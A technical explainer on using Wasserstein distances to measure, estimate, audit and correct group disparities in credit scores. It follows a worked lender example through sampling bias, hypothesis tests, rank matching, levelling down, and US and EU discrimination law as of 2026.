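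A single training step can also move scores in the wrong direction. If the lender draws one applicant from each of its original groups, the group B applicant has the higher score in 3 of the 16 possible pairs. In those pairs, the penalty pushes the group B applicant's score down, even though group B scores lower at every rank.

Rare groups make this worse. Batch sizes in the *findr* experiments ranged from 32 to 256. On Give Me Some Credit, even a batch of 256 contains on average only five people aged 25 or under, and 0.6 defaulters in that age group. Most batches therefore contain no young defaulters, so a program that calculates the penalty batch by batch usually can't make one of the two comparisons that equalized odds requires.

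One solution is a penalty that small samples can estimate without bias. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) uses the energy distance:

$$2E|X - Y| - E|X - X'| - E|Y - Y'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are the scores of two random people from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ of two from the other. For the two identical groups, this is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Each term is an average over pairs, so a batch with at least two people from each group gives the right answer on average. In the paper's regression experiment, training with biased gradients needed the larger of two batch sizes, 50 instead of 4, to reach a low error on new data. With unbiased gradients, a small batch was enough.

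The energy distance equals twice the area under the squared difference between the two distribution functions. This makes it close to the penalty of Franks and Miroshnikov, who also use an unbiased estimate and draw 1,024 people from each group for every batch. Like $W_1$, the energy distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. But squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so it no longer measures the average gap in approval rates.

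A developer can also keep a Wasserstein penalty and improve the estimate of the distance. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) uses a method by Risser and colleagues for the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. For each batch, the model scores a fixed number of extra people from each group, and the program uses their scores to estimate the two groups' distribution functions. The program doesn't calculate gradients for the extra people, so scoring them takes little extra memory, but scoring too many would slow training.

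*Fairness with Continuous Optimal Transport* (2021) learns the transport by stochastic gradient descent instead of matching one finite sample to another. This method did better than sample matching when data for the transport problem was scarce, and about equally well otherwise. For squared distances, *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) proves that the gradients of an optimal transport penalty calculated from a sample approach those for the whole population as the sample grows.

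## Estimating the distance from samples and auditing with it

An auditor usually has scores for only a sample of people. Even if two groups have identical score distributions, samples from them will differ by chance, so the measured Wasserstein-1 distance is almost never zero. With small samples, this difference can be as large as a disparity worth worrying about.

### The plug-in estimate

The usual approach is to treat the sample as if it were the population, which *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) calls the plug-in estimator. To estimate $D$, the auditor sorts the sampled scores in each group, builds the reference from them and measures each group's distance to it.

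Suppose an auditor samples four of the lender's group A applicants, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and two from group B, with scores of 0.1 and 0.3. Each group B score covers half the ranks, so 0.1 pairs with 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.3 pairs with 0.4 and 0.8. The average gap is 0.25, compared with a true distance of 0.2. Group A is the majority, so its sample is the estimated W1 barycenter, and $D$ is group B's share of the applicants (0.25) times the estimated distance (0.25), or 0.0625. The true value is 0.05. If the auditor used group B's share of the sample, one third, $D$ would be 0.083. The choice of share matters whenever an auditor deliberately oversamples a small group.

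Jiang and colleagues prove that the estimate of $D$ approaches the true value as a random sample grows. Because scores lie on a line, the typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. For distributions of $d \geq 3$ features, the bound in *Statistical optimal transport* shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller sample. With ten features, halving that bound takes about a thousand times as many people.

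### Why the estimate is too high

Write $\hat F_A$ and $\hat F_B$ for the distribution functions of the two samples. Each is correct on average at every $t$. But the absolute value turns errors in either direction into a positive distance, so

$$E\,|\hat F_A(t) - \hat F_B(t)| \;\ge\; |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|.$$

Adding this up over all $t$ shows that the plug-in distance is, on average, at least as large as the true one.

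The bias is easy to calculate when both groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the auditor samples $n$ people from each. The share of a sample scoring at most $t$ has variance $t(1-t)/n$, so the difference between the two shares has variance $2t(1-t)/n$. This difference is roughly normal with mean zero, and the average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The expected area between the two functions is therefore

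$$E[\hat W_1] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \int_0^1 \sqrt{t(1-t)} \, dt = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{8} \approx \frac{0.443}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For groups of different sizes, $1/n_A + 1/n_B$ replaces $2/n$. The true distance is zero in every row of this table:

| Sampled from A | Sampled from B | Average measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.044 |
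| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.063 |

The bias nearly vanishes when one group scores clearly higher at every rank, because the distance is then the gap between the groups' averages, and sample averages have no bias. With 100 applicants from each of the lender's groups, the plug-in estimate averages 0.200, which is correct to three decimals. Sampling noise therefore makes fair models look unfair but barely exaggerates a large disparity. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) describes the same pattern for the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. When one person is sampled from each of two groups whose scores have the same distribution, the estimate of that squared distance averages twice the variance of the scores.

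### Small groups

A huge sample from the majority can't make up for a small one from the minority, as the last two rows of the table show. The frequency weights in $D$ hide this noise, just as they hide a rare group's disparity. If 20 of 400 sampled applicants belong to a minority whose scores have the same uniform distribution as everyone else's, the measured distance between the groups averages 0.072, but $D$ computed against the pooled distribution averages 0.007.

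Sampling 200 people from each group instead would reduce the average distance due to chance from 0.072 to 0.031. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) give guidance on choosing group sizes for yes-or-no classifiers, but not for whole score distributions.

The German Credit results of Jiang and colleagues come from a test set of 330 people. Even if both age groups' scores came from the same uniform distribution, the measured distance between them would average about 0.034 or more. Less spread-out scores would give a smaller average. Rank matching left a distance of 0.023, so it may have removed all the real difference. The penalized model's distance of 0.003 would be surprisingly low for so few people if its scores were well spread, which fits the earlier suspicion that this model gave almost everyone the same score.

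*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds the same upward bias in measures that summarize performance gaps across many groups. The bias is worst when some groups are small. Auditors sometimes drop the small groups in response, which the paper warns can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) adds that accuracy, precision and recall move in jumps as a small sample grows. Approval rates do too, since in a group of ten they can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. $W_1$ changes more smoothly because it averages over thresholds, but it is still biased upward.

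### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether a measured distance is larger than chance would produce. If the two groups have the same score distribution, shuffling the group labels should not systematically change the distance. The auditor shuffles the labels many times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and recalculates the distance each time. If $k$ of $K$ shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(k+1)/(K+1)$. The scores need sorting only once, so each shuffle takes little computation.

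Suppose the auditor had seen only eight applicants, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in group A and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in group B. There are 70 ways to divide these applicants into two groups of four. In 34 of them the distance is at least the observed 0.2, so the exact p-value is 0.49, and the average distance over all 70 is 0.197. The lender's disparity would therefore be unremarkable in a sample this small. With 100 people in each group and uniform scores, chance alone produces a distance above about 0.08 only one time in twenty.

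With many groups, the auditor can shuffle all the labels together and record the largest distance in each shuffle. Comparing the original maximum with these values accounts for chance, since at least one of many small groups is likely to have a large distance by accident.

The test only addresses whether the distributions are identical. Given enough data, it will reject a model with a distance of 0.002, which may be too small to matter. If a regulator accepts any model the test doesn't reject, a company can pass by collecting very little data. The regulator can reverse this incentive by requiring the company to show that the distance is below a limit. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains how to design fairness metrics from hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and reports experiments in which such metrics encouraged collecting more data.

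### Bootstrap intervals

An auditor can use the bootstrap to get a range of plausible distances. The auditor draws people from each group's sample with replacement, recalculates the reference and the distances, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated distances form the interval. With 100 people from each of the lender's groups, a typical interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.26.

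This works because the lender's groups clearly differ. When groups are alike, resampling adds more noise to the sampling noise already present. For two uniform samples of 100, the bootstrap distances average about 0.063, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the already inflated sample average of 0.044. The interval will almost always exclude the true distance of zero, because it can include zero only if some resamples match exactly. Subtracting the bootstrap's bias estimate (0.063 − 0.044) from the sample distance still leaves an average of 0.025. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* likewise warns that a naive bootstrap adds variability that a simple bias correction doesn't account for.

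It is safer to run a permutation test first and to rely on a bootstrap interval only when the distance is well above what shuffling produces.

### A guarantee that needs 112,000 people

Jiang and colleagues give a sample size at which the true $D$ is unlikely to exceed its estimate by much. With $K$ groups, an allowed error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, each group's sample and the sample from the reference must contain at least

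$$\frac{16 \, \ln(2K/\delta) \, K^2 \max(1, L)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

people, where $L$ is an upper limit on any group's distance from the reference. Scores between 0 and 1 allow $L = 1$. For two groups, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 16 × 4.38 × 4 / 0.0025, or about 112,000 people per group.

That is far more than necessary, because the proof bounds the largest gap between the sample and population distribution functions, although the distance depends only on the average gap. The proof also adds an allowance for errors in the estimated group frequencies, which produces the factor $K^2$.

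If the auditor knows the frequencies of two groups, a shorter argument works. With $n$ people per group, changing one person's score changes the plug-in distance by at most $1/n$. By McDiarmid's inequality, the estimate therefore falls more than $\varepsilon$ below its own average with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$. Since that average is never below the true distance, about 1,200 people per group are enough for the same error and confidence. The same bound holds for $D$, because with two groups and any of the usual computed references, $D$ is at most half the distance between the groups. But with only 100 people per group, the true distance could exceed the estimate by 0.17.

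Both guarantees assume that the model was fixed before the auditor drew the sample. A model trained to make the distance small on a sample will look fairer on that sample than on new people, so the audit needs data that was not used in training.

### How far the data must move

Several recent tests keep the model fixed and use a Wasserstein distance to measure the smallest change in people's features or outcomes that would make the model satisfy a fairness criterion. This projection distance is in units of the data, unlike $W_1$ between groups, which is in units of scores.

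Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026) develop such a test in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*. Their main criterion is that the groups' average predictions are equal. For a linear model with coefficients $\rho$ and a gap $\Delta$ between the average predictions, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{projection distance} = \frac{\sqrt{p_A \, p_B} \; |\Delta|}{\lVert \rho \rVert}.$$

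If the lender's scores came from a linear model with one feature and a coefficient of 0.1, the gap of 0.2 would give a projection distance of 0.87. With a coefficient of 0.5 and the same scores, the projection distance would be 0.17. $W_1$ between the groups is 0.2 in both cases. Adding 0.2 to every score in group B makes the averages equal, so the projection distance becomes zero, but $W_1$ is still 0.05.

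The test multiplies the squared projection distance by the sample size and compares the result with a scaled chi-square distribution, so it doesn't need the shuffling that a permutation test does. In simulations with linear regression, it detected unfairness about as often as a permutation test in samples of more than 130 people, and slightly less often in smaller ones. It also raised fewer false alarms, and a stricter test would show the same pattern. An average experiment took 2.7 seconds, compared with 35.9 for the permutation test.

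The paper then tests six types of model that predict Portuguese pupils' final grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, using a dataset of 649 observations. For mathematics grades, no model's average predictions differed significantly between girls and boys. For Portuguese-language grades, all six p-values were 0.03 or lower, and five models predicted higher average grades for girls, by 0.25 to 0.38 points. The sixth model's difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.01, even though its predictions averaged only 0.07 points lower for girls.

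A second test found differences between predicted house prices in more and less polluted parts of Boston, with p-values below one in 100 billion. Li, Park and Dao Duc also rank the features that would have to change to remove the gap, and the share of lower-status residents comes first. But in a linear model, the smallest adjustment moves every feature in proportion to its coefficient, so the features are ranked by their squared coefficients. Measuring a feature in different units could therefore change its rank.

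### Allowing a tolerance and requiring a benefit

*Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of distance. Its null hypothesis is that a $W_1$ distance between scores is at most $\varepsilon$ and the expected benefit of the decisions is at least $r$, which for a lender might be a minimum expected repayment. The test statistic is based on how far the sample's features would have to move for both conditions to hold.

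However, the $W_1$ in their definition compares the scores the whole population would receive if everyone belonged to one group with the scores it would receive if everyone belonged to the other, whereas the usual distance compares the two groups' actual scores. The two match only if features have the same distribution in both groups. A group-blind model gives a person the same score either way, so it always meets the tolerance, even if one group's actual scores are far lower.

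In the simulations, as expected, a policy is more likely to fail the test when the required benefit is larger. But no buyer in the simulated pricing problem can have a benefit above 2, so no policy can meet the strictest requirements, 2.4 and 2.8. On three real datasets, including COMPAS, stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small) made the model less accurate and the test less likely to reject it. The test rejected less often partly because regularization raised the critical value that the statistic has to exceed. The test is also conservative by design, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

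### Auditing a stream of scores

A service that scores millions of people may not want to store every score. *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances* (Basu and Chanda, 2025) gives an algorithm that divides the scale into narrow buckets but keeps counters for only a limited number of them. When a score arrives in a bucket without a counter and no counter is free, the algorithm subtracts the median count from all counters, which frees the smallest ones. The remaining counts give an approximate distribution function for each group. Offices that hold separate data can merge their counters without sharing individual scores. For $n$ scores, memory grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

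The audit covered two models trained on ACS Income, a US census dataset, and compared men and women in 416,625 records from ten sources. One model predicted income in dollars, and the other predicted whether income exceeded $40,000.

| Model | Bucket width | Buckets needed for an error below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 10 | 12,500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.01 | 750 |

The error here is relative to the exact distance between the bucketed scores, so it measures the loss from compression, not sampling error. Sampling error is tiny with this many people. Two groups sampled from the same uniform score distribution would have a measured distance of only about 0.001.

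For scores between 0 and 1, an auditor hardly needs the algorithm. A bucket width of 0.01 gives only 100 buckets, so exact counts for both groups fit in a table of 200 numbers, and rounding each score to the middle of its bucket changes the distance by at most 0.01. The algorithm is more useful for outputs without a fixed range, such as income.

### When the population changes

Next year's applicants may differ from those in the audit sample, but $D$ is fairly robust to such changes. Suppose scores move by an average of at most 0.01 across the population and the group frequencies stay the same. By the triangle inequality, each group's distance to the old reference grows by at most its own average movement, so $D$ with the W1 barycenter rises by at most 0.01. For the lender, $D$ can't exceed 0.06. But if only group B's scores move, they could move by 0.04 on average, and the distance between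 the groups could rise from 0.2 to 0.24. If group B were 5% of applicants, that distance could reach 0.4.

Gaps in yes-or-no decisions are less stable, because a small shift can push many people across the threshold. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) calculates the largest gap over all populations within a given Wasserstein distance of the sample, allowing features to change but not groups or outcomes. The algorithm finds how far each person is from the model's decision boundary, then uses the permitted movement on the people whose changed decisions widen the gap most per unit of distance.

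If nobody's features can move by more than $r$, the paper gives a simple limit:

$$\text{worst gap} \le \text{measured gap} + \frac{\text{share of people within } r \text{ of the boundary}}{\text{frequency of the smaller group}}.$$

With 2% of people that close to the boundary, the allowance is 8 percentage points when the smaller group is 25% of the population and 40 points when it is 5%. A small group is therefore much harder to certify, even with unlimited data.

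The paper also proves that, with high probability, the worst gap calculated from a large enough sample is at least the true gap, provided the radius is at least a constant divided by the square root of the sample size. The constant depends on the range of models under consideration, so the sample size alone doesn't determine a safe radius.

Ehyaei and colleagues showed how unstable ordinary audits are by drawing 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. Fairness measures varied widely between samples even when the model stayed the same, especially on a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. On that dataset, they also retrained a model on each sample and calculated the worst gap for a radius of 0.01. As intended, it was usually larger than the gap in the full data.

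### Wrong and missing group labels

The two projection tests and the worst-case audit of Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the recorded groups are correct, so they never move anyone between groups. But lenders may not know an applicant's race and may have to infer it, for example from a surname and address.

Suppose a share $e_A$ of the people labelled A really belong to B, and a share $e_B$ of those labelled B really belong to A. If these mistakes are unrelated to scores within each true group, each labelled group is a mixture of the two real ones. Subtracting the distribution functions gives

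$$\text{measured } W_1 = |1 - e_A - e_B| \; W_1(S_A, S_B).$$

If the lender mislabels 10% of each group, 25 of the 700 applicants labelled A and 75 of the 300 labelled B are in the wrong group. The measured distance falls from 0.2 to 0.143. If group B were only 5% of applicants, two thirds of the people labelled B would belong to A, and the measured distance would fall to 0.063. An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured distance by the factor in the formula, but this also magnifies the sampling noise.

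Mistakes that depend on the score can instead increase the measured distance. If the group B applicants with a score of 0.6 live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group A, an address-based method may label all of them A. Group B then appears to contain only scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the measured distance rises to 0.31. The auditor can count each person partly in both groups, according to the estimated probabilities, instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group. This gives the right distributions only if the probabilities are also correct, on average, among people with the same score.

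If people leave out their group at random, missing labels only shrink the sample. But the people who answer don't represent their group if high or low scorers are more likely to leave it out. When a share $u$ of a group is missing, the group's true distribution can be up to $u$ away from the observed one. With 10% missing from each group, the measured distance between the groups could be wrong by as much as 0.2, which is as large as the lender's entire disparity.

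## What matching to the reference does to individuals, and what the law allows

When the lender matches every group to the same reference, $D$ falls to zero, but two applicants with the same original score can end up with different scores because they belong to different groups. Some people consider this unfair in itself, and discrimination law often restricts it.

### Equal scores before, unequal scores after

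Both of the lender's groups include applicants who score 0.2 and applicants who score 0.6. The adjusted score depends on an applicant's rank within their group, and the same score ranks higher in group B.

| Original score | Group | Rank | W1 barycenter | W2 barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| 0.6 | B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

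With the W2 barycenter and a threshold of 0.3, the lender approves the group B applicant who started at 0.2 but refuses the group A applicant with the same starting score. With a threshold of 0.7, it also approves the group B applicant who started at 0.6 and refuses the group A applicant who started there.

Rank matching can change the order of two applicants only if they are in different groups. Pairing each of the four group A scores with each of the four group B scores gives 16 pairs. Before the adjustment, the group A applicant is ahead in 11 pairs, behind in 3 and tied in 2. Afterwards, each group is ahead in 6 pairs and 4 are tied. The order reverses in only one pair, where a group B applicant with a score of 0.3 passes a group A applicant with 0.4.

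Reversals are more common when the groups' scores overlap less. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) describes a college that admits half of its applicants from two equally large groups. One group's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 1. Using raw scores, the college admits everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. After full matching to the W2 barycenter, it admits the top half of each group. Every rejected applicant from the higher-scoring group then has a better raw score than every admitted applicant from the lower-scoring group.

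### The individual-fairness objection

Dwork and colleagues required a rule to treat similar people similarly. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, apply this idea to score adjustment and use the original score as the measure of similarity. For some constant $K$, any two applicants with original scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ should receive adjusted scores that satisfy

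$$|s'_1 - s'_2| \le K \, |s_1 - s_2|,$$

whatever their groups. The two applicants with 0.6 have an original difference of zero, so the right-hand side is zero for every $K$. Their adjusted scores differ by 0.225. Under mild conditions, Xu and Strohmer prove that no $K$ works for the W2 barycenter, or even for a partial move towards it, unless the groups already had the same distribution.

The lender can meet a weaker requirement, under which applicants whose original scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ must end up less than $\delta$ apart. This allows a small difference between people with the same original score. If the lender wants applicants with equal original scores to finish no more than 0.1 apart, it can move scores 44% of the way to the W2 barycenter, which reduces the distance between the groups from 0.2 to 0.11.

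Xu and Strohmer trace the conflict to two notions of similarity. Individual fairness compares people by their position in the whole population, while rank matching compares them by their position in their own group. Which comparison is right depends on what the original scores measure.

### The reply that scores may carry past bias

If past discrimination lowered group B's scores, applicants with equal scores aren't necessarily equally good borrowers. The group B applicant with 0.2 might be as good a borrower as the group A applicant with 0.4, who has the same rank within their own group. Giving both the same adjusted score would then treat similar people similarly, which the original scores did not do.

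Zehlike and colleagues consider two opposing assumptions from earlier work. Under "what you see is what you get", the scores describe people accurately and need no correction. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same true distribution, and any difference in scores comes from bias or faulty measurement. Their method moves each score a fraction $\theta$ of the way to its matched score in the W2 barycenter, as geometric repair does. The lender chooses $\theta$ according to how much of the gap it attributes to bias, from 0 for the first assumption to 1 for the second. At $\theta = 0.5$, of the two applicants who started at 0.6, the one in group A receives 0.5625 and the one in group B receives 0.675.

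Moving scores halfway to the reference doesn't necessarily bring decisions halfway to parity under the usual legal measures. Suppose the college's scores are spread evenly within each group. At $\theta = 0.5$ it admits 25% of the lower-scoring group and 75% of the other, so the lower rate is a third of the higher. To satisfy the 80% rule of thumb from US employment practice, it would need a $\theta$ of about 0.89.

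Zehlike and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated people in six groups of equal size, three of them disadvantaged. The table shows how many top-ranked people a decision-maker has to select before a group's share of those selected reaches 80% of its share of the population.

| Group | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least disadvantaged of the three | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
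| Middle | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Most disadvantaged | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

The group that needed the most help gained the least. In theory, full matching gives every group its proportional share at any cutoff, so with a figure of 91,000, this implementation fell far short. Part of the reason may be that the simulated scores were whole numbers, which produced ties.

Zehlike and colleagues suggest a high $\theta$ when the data are probably biased and when a decision shapes someone's future or concerns a basic need, as with college admission, large loans or housing. They favour a lower value when a decision mainly rewards past performance, and give job applications and small lines of credit as possible examples. Each group can also have its own $\theta$. If a usually disadvantaged group scores above the barycenter, a high $\theta$ would lower its scores, so they advise checking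 each group's results first.

The reply assumes that the groups' true distributions are equal, which the scores can't confirm because nobody observes those distributions. Rank matching also requires that the bias left the order within each group intact. If missing credit records pushed group B's most reliable borrower to the bottom of the group, rank matching would leave that borrower there. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that without a model of how the measurement went wrong, a developer can't tell which people the error affected, and equalizing the groups may correct too much.

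### Levelling down

An adjustment can also reach parity by making some people worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. The lender's adjustment to the W2 barycenter is an example of levelling down when the threshold is 0.55.

| Scores | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
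| Original | 50% | 25% |
| Matched to the W2 barycenter | 25% | 25% |
| Matched to the W1 barycenter | 50% | 50% |

The group A applicants with scores of 0.6 drop to 0.525 and lose their loans. The group B applicants with scores of 0.3 rise to 0.525, which is still too low to get a loan. These changes bring $D$ to zero without benefiting anyone.

The lender could lower its threshold to 0.5 and approve half of each group. But if its original scores are calibrated and it needs a 55% chance of repayment to break even, it would lose money on the newly approved applicants.

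Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why levelling down is so common. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity rule, and changing decisions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least. Refusing borderline applicants in the better-off group and approving them in the other group both reduce accuracy only a little, so the best solution does some of both. The researchers ran published examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. Standard fairness reports show only the gap between groups, so a reader can't tell whether it closed because the better-off group's approval rate fell or because the other group's rose. An auditor can solve this by reporting each group's approval rate before and after the adjustment.

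The W1 barycenter avoids levelling down in the table because group A is the majority and the higher-scoring group. If group B made up 75% of the applicants instead, its distribution would be the W1 barycenter. The lender would then lower group A's scores by 0.2 on average and raise nobody's. The W1 barycenter therefore leaves the larger group's scores unchanged, whether or not that group is the higher-scoring one.

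This leads to a different objection, that the majority sets the norm for everyone else. Zehlike and colleagues prefer the W2 barycenter partly because it lies between the groups. But with frequency weights, group A's scores count three times as much as group B's, so the majority still dominates the barycenter.

The choice between the two references matters less when the number of loans is fixed, because both put the applicants in the same order. Suppose the lender has 600 applicants from group A, 200 from group B and money for 400 loans. Using the original scores, it would lend to everyone who scored at least 0.6 and to 50 of the 150 group A applicants who scored 0.4. After matching to either barycenter, those 50 loans go to the 50 group B applicants who started at 0.3, so each loss in group A allows a gain in group B.

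Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified when a resource is scarce or the advantage was never deserved. For example, US colleges could not afford to fund every sports team at the level of their prestigious men's teams. They find it much harder to justify in cancer screening, where missing more tumours in one group does nothing for patients in another. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the lender had to approve at least half of each group at its 0.55 threshold, it could approve the group B applicants with 0.3 and leave group A unchanged.

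### Inequality within a matched group

Matching two groups' score distributions can widen gaps within a group. Suppose the group B applicants with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 are recent immigrants, and those with 0.3 and 0.6 are not. Matching group B to group A's distribution gives the immigrants 0.2 and 0.4 and the others 0.6 and 0.8, so the gap between the two subgroups' averages grows from 0.3 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, matching closes the approval gap between A and B by raising the others' approval rate from 50% to 100%, while the immigrants' rate stays at zero.

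A company could exploit this by favouring a convenient part of a group. Xu and Strohmer list such "subset targeting" among three standard criticisms of parity. The other two concern lost accuracy and careless selection. They argue that choosing the most accurate fair rule partly answers those two, but they do not claim this for subset targeting.

The lender can treat the immigrants as a separate group if it has the data. Zehlike and colleagues suggest splitting a disadvantaged group that contains a high-scoring subgroup, and using a low $\theta$ for the high scorers so that they keep their scores. But each split leaves fewer people in each group for estimating ranks, and somebody has to decide which subgroups to treat separately.

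### Parity among people of equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* compares people with the same underlying ability. In its example, a school predicts students' grades from homework and class participation. Bias may affect this evidence, so equally able students from different groups may have different records. The paper calls predictions counterfactually fair if their distribution would stay the same when a student's group is changed, their ability is kept the same, and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour in class, are redrawn. It proves that, in its causal model, this is equivalent to predictions having the same distribution in every group at each level of ability.

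Ordinary parity can hold while this condition fails. Suppose half the students in each of two equally large groups have high ability:

| | High ability | Low ability |
|---|---|---|
| First group's scores | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Second group's scores | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.6 |

Both groups have the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so $D$ is zero. But high-ability students average 0.7 in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

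The best correction under squared error matches ranks to the W2 barycenter separately within each ability level. In both groups, high-ability students then receive 0.5 and 0.8, and low-ability students receive 0.2 and 0.5.

The paper assumes that ability is independent of group. Under that assumption, if scores have the same distribution in every group at each ability level, they also have the same distribution in every group overall. Requiring equality at each ability level is therefore stricter than strong demographic parity. If a lender used the same rule but believed that ability to repay differed between groups, the groups' overall scores could still differ.

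The method also assumes that the school can work out each student's ability exactly from their features and group. This is the hardest part, since a biased estimate would bring the bias back. Ability is continuous, so the method divides it into intervals and matches ranks within each. The paper's bounds on unfairness and extra error shrink roughly like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving them takes about eight times as many people. With 1,000 students, a 5% minority and ten intervals, each interval would contain only about five minority students.

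### United States law in late 2026

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Rank matching risks a disparate treatment claim because the final score depends on the applicant's group. $D$ is more relevant to disparate impact because it measures a difference in results, whatever the lender intended.

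The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main federal statute for most consumer loans. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that on April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that effectively ends disparate-impact liability under the Act, with an effective date of July 21, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes the rule as the bureau's first such reading of the law in nearly 50 years, adopted even though most of the about 64,500 comments opposed it.

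The same rule makes it harder for lenders to openly consider group membership. Special-purpose credit programs let a lender serve people it would otherwise tend to turn down. Venable reports that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for these programs.

The change is part of a wider policy. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to drop disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department has since dropped it for organisations that receive federal funds, and that the regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its supervisory guidance.

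Housing is the main exception. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) stresses that the new credit rule doesn't affect that decision, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation. A large $D$ therefore remains a greater legal risk for a mortgage lender than for a credit-card company.

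The law still limits disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out rank matching by these groups. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-based college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, and Weerts and colleagues note that its reasoning may apply more widely.

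A US lender that matches ranks by race or sex would therefore risk a disparate treatment claim to remove a disparity that its federal credit regulator no longer treats as a violation. Using group data only in training is safer. Weerts and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that such methods may be lawful because they remove bias from the process without applying different rules to different people. Training a group-blind model with a Wasserstein penalty is one such method.

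### European Union law

EU law makes a similar distinction but still prohibits both kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. There is no fixed threshold, but Zehlike and colleagues report that legal scholars look for a selection rate below about 75% of the favoured group's, and that larger gaps are harder to justify. A lender therefore has a legal reason to reduce a disparity even if it can't eliminate it.

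Correcting scores by group may itself count as direct discrimination, unless it qualifies as positive action, the EU term for measures that compensate for disadvantage. The Court of Justice has allowed this only within narrow limits, mostly in cases about women's employment:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for equally qualified women because the employer still considered each man's individual circumstances.
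- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that most score adjustments would be unlawful if courts treat them as quotas. A preference would have to act only as a tie-breaker, for instance between candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05, and someone would have to be able to override it. The lender's adjustment goes further, automatically putting a group B applicant with a score of 0.3 ahead of a group A applicant with 0.4.

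Zehlike and colleagues defend their method by arguing that $\theta$ sets no fixed quota and preserves information about each person's qualifications. They also say that a human must be able to overrule the result, and that corrections are easier to defend during a model's development than after candidates have received their scores. The argument about quotas is weak at $\theta = 1$, because full matching gives each group its proportional share however many people the college admits.

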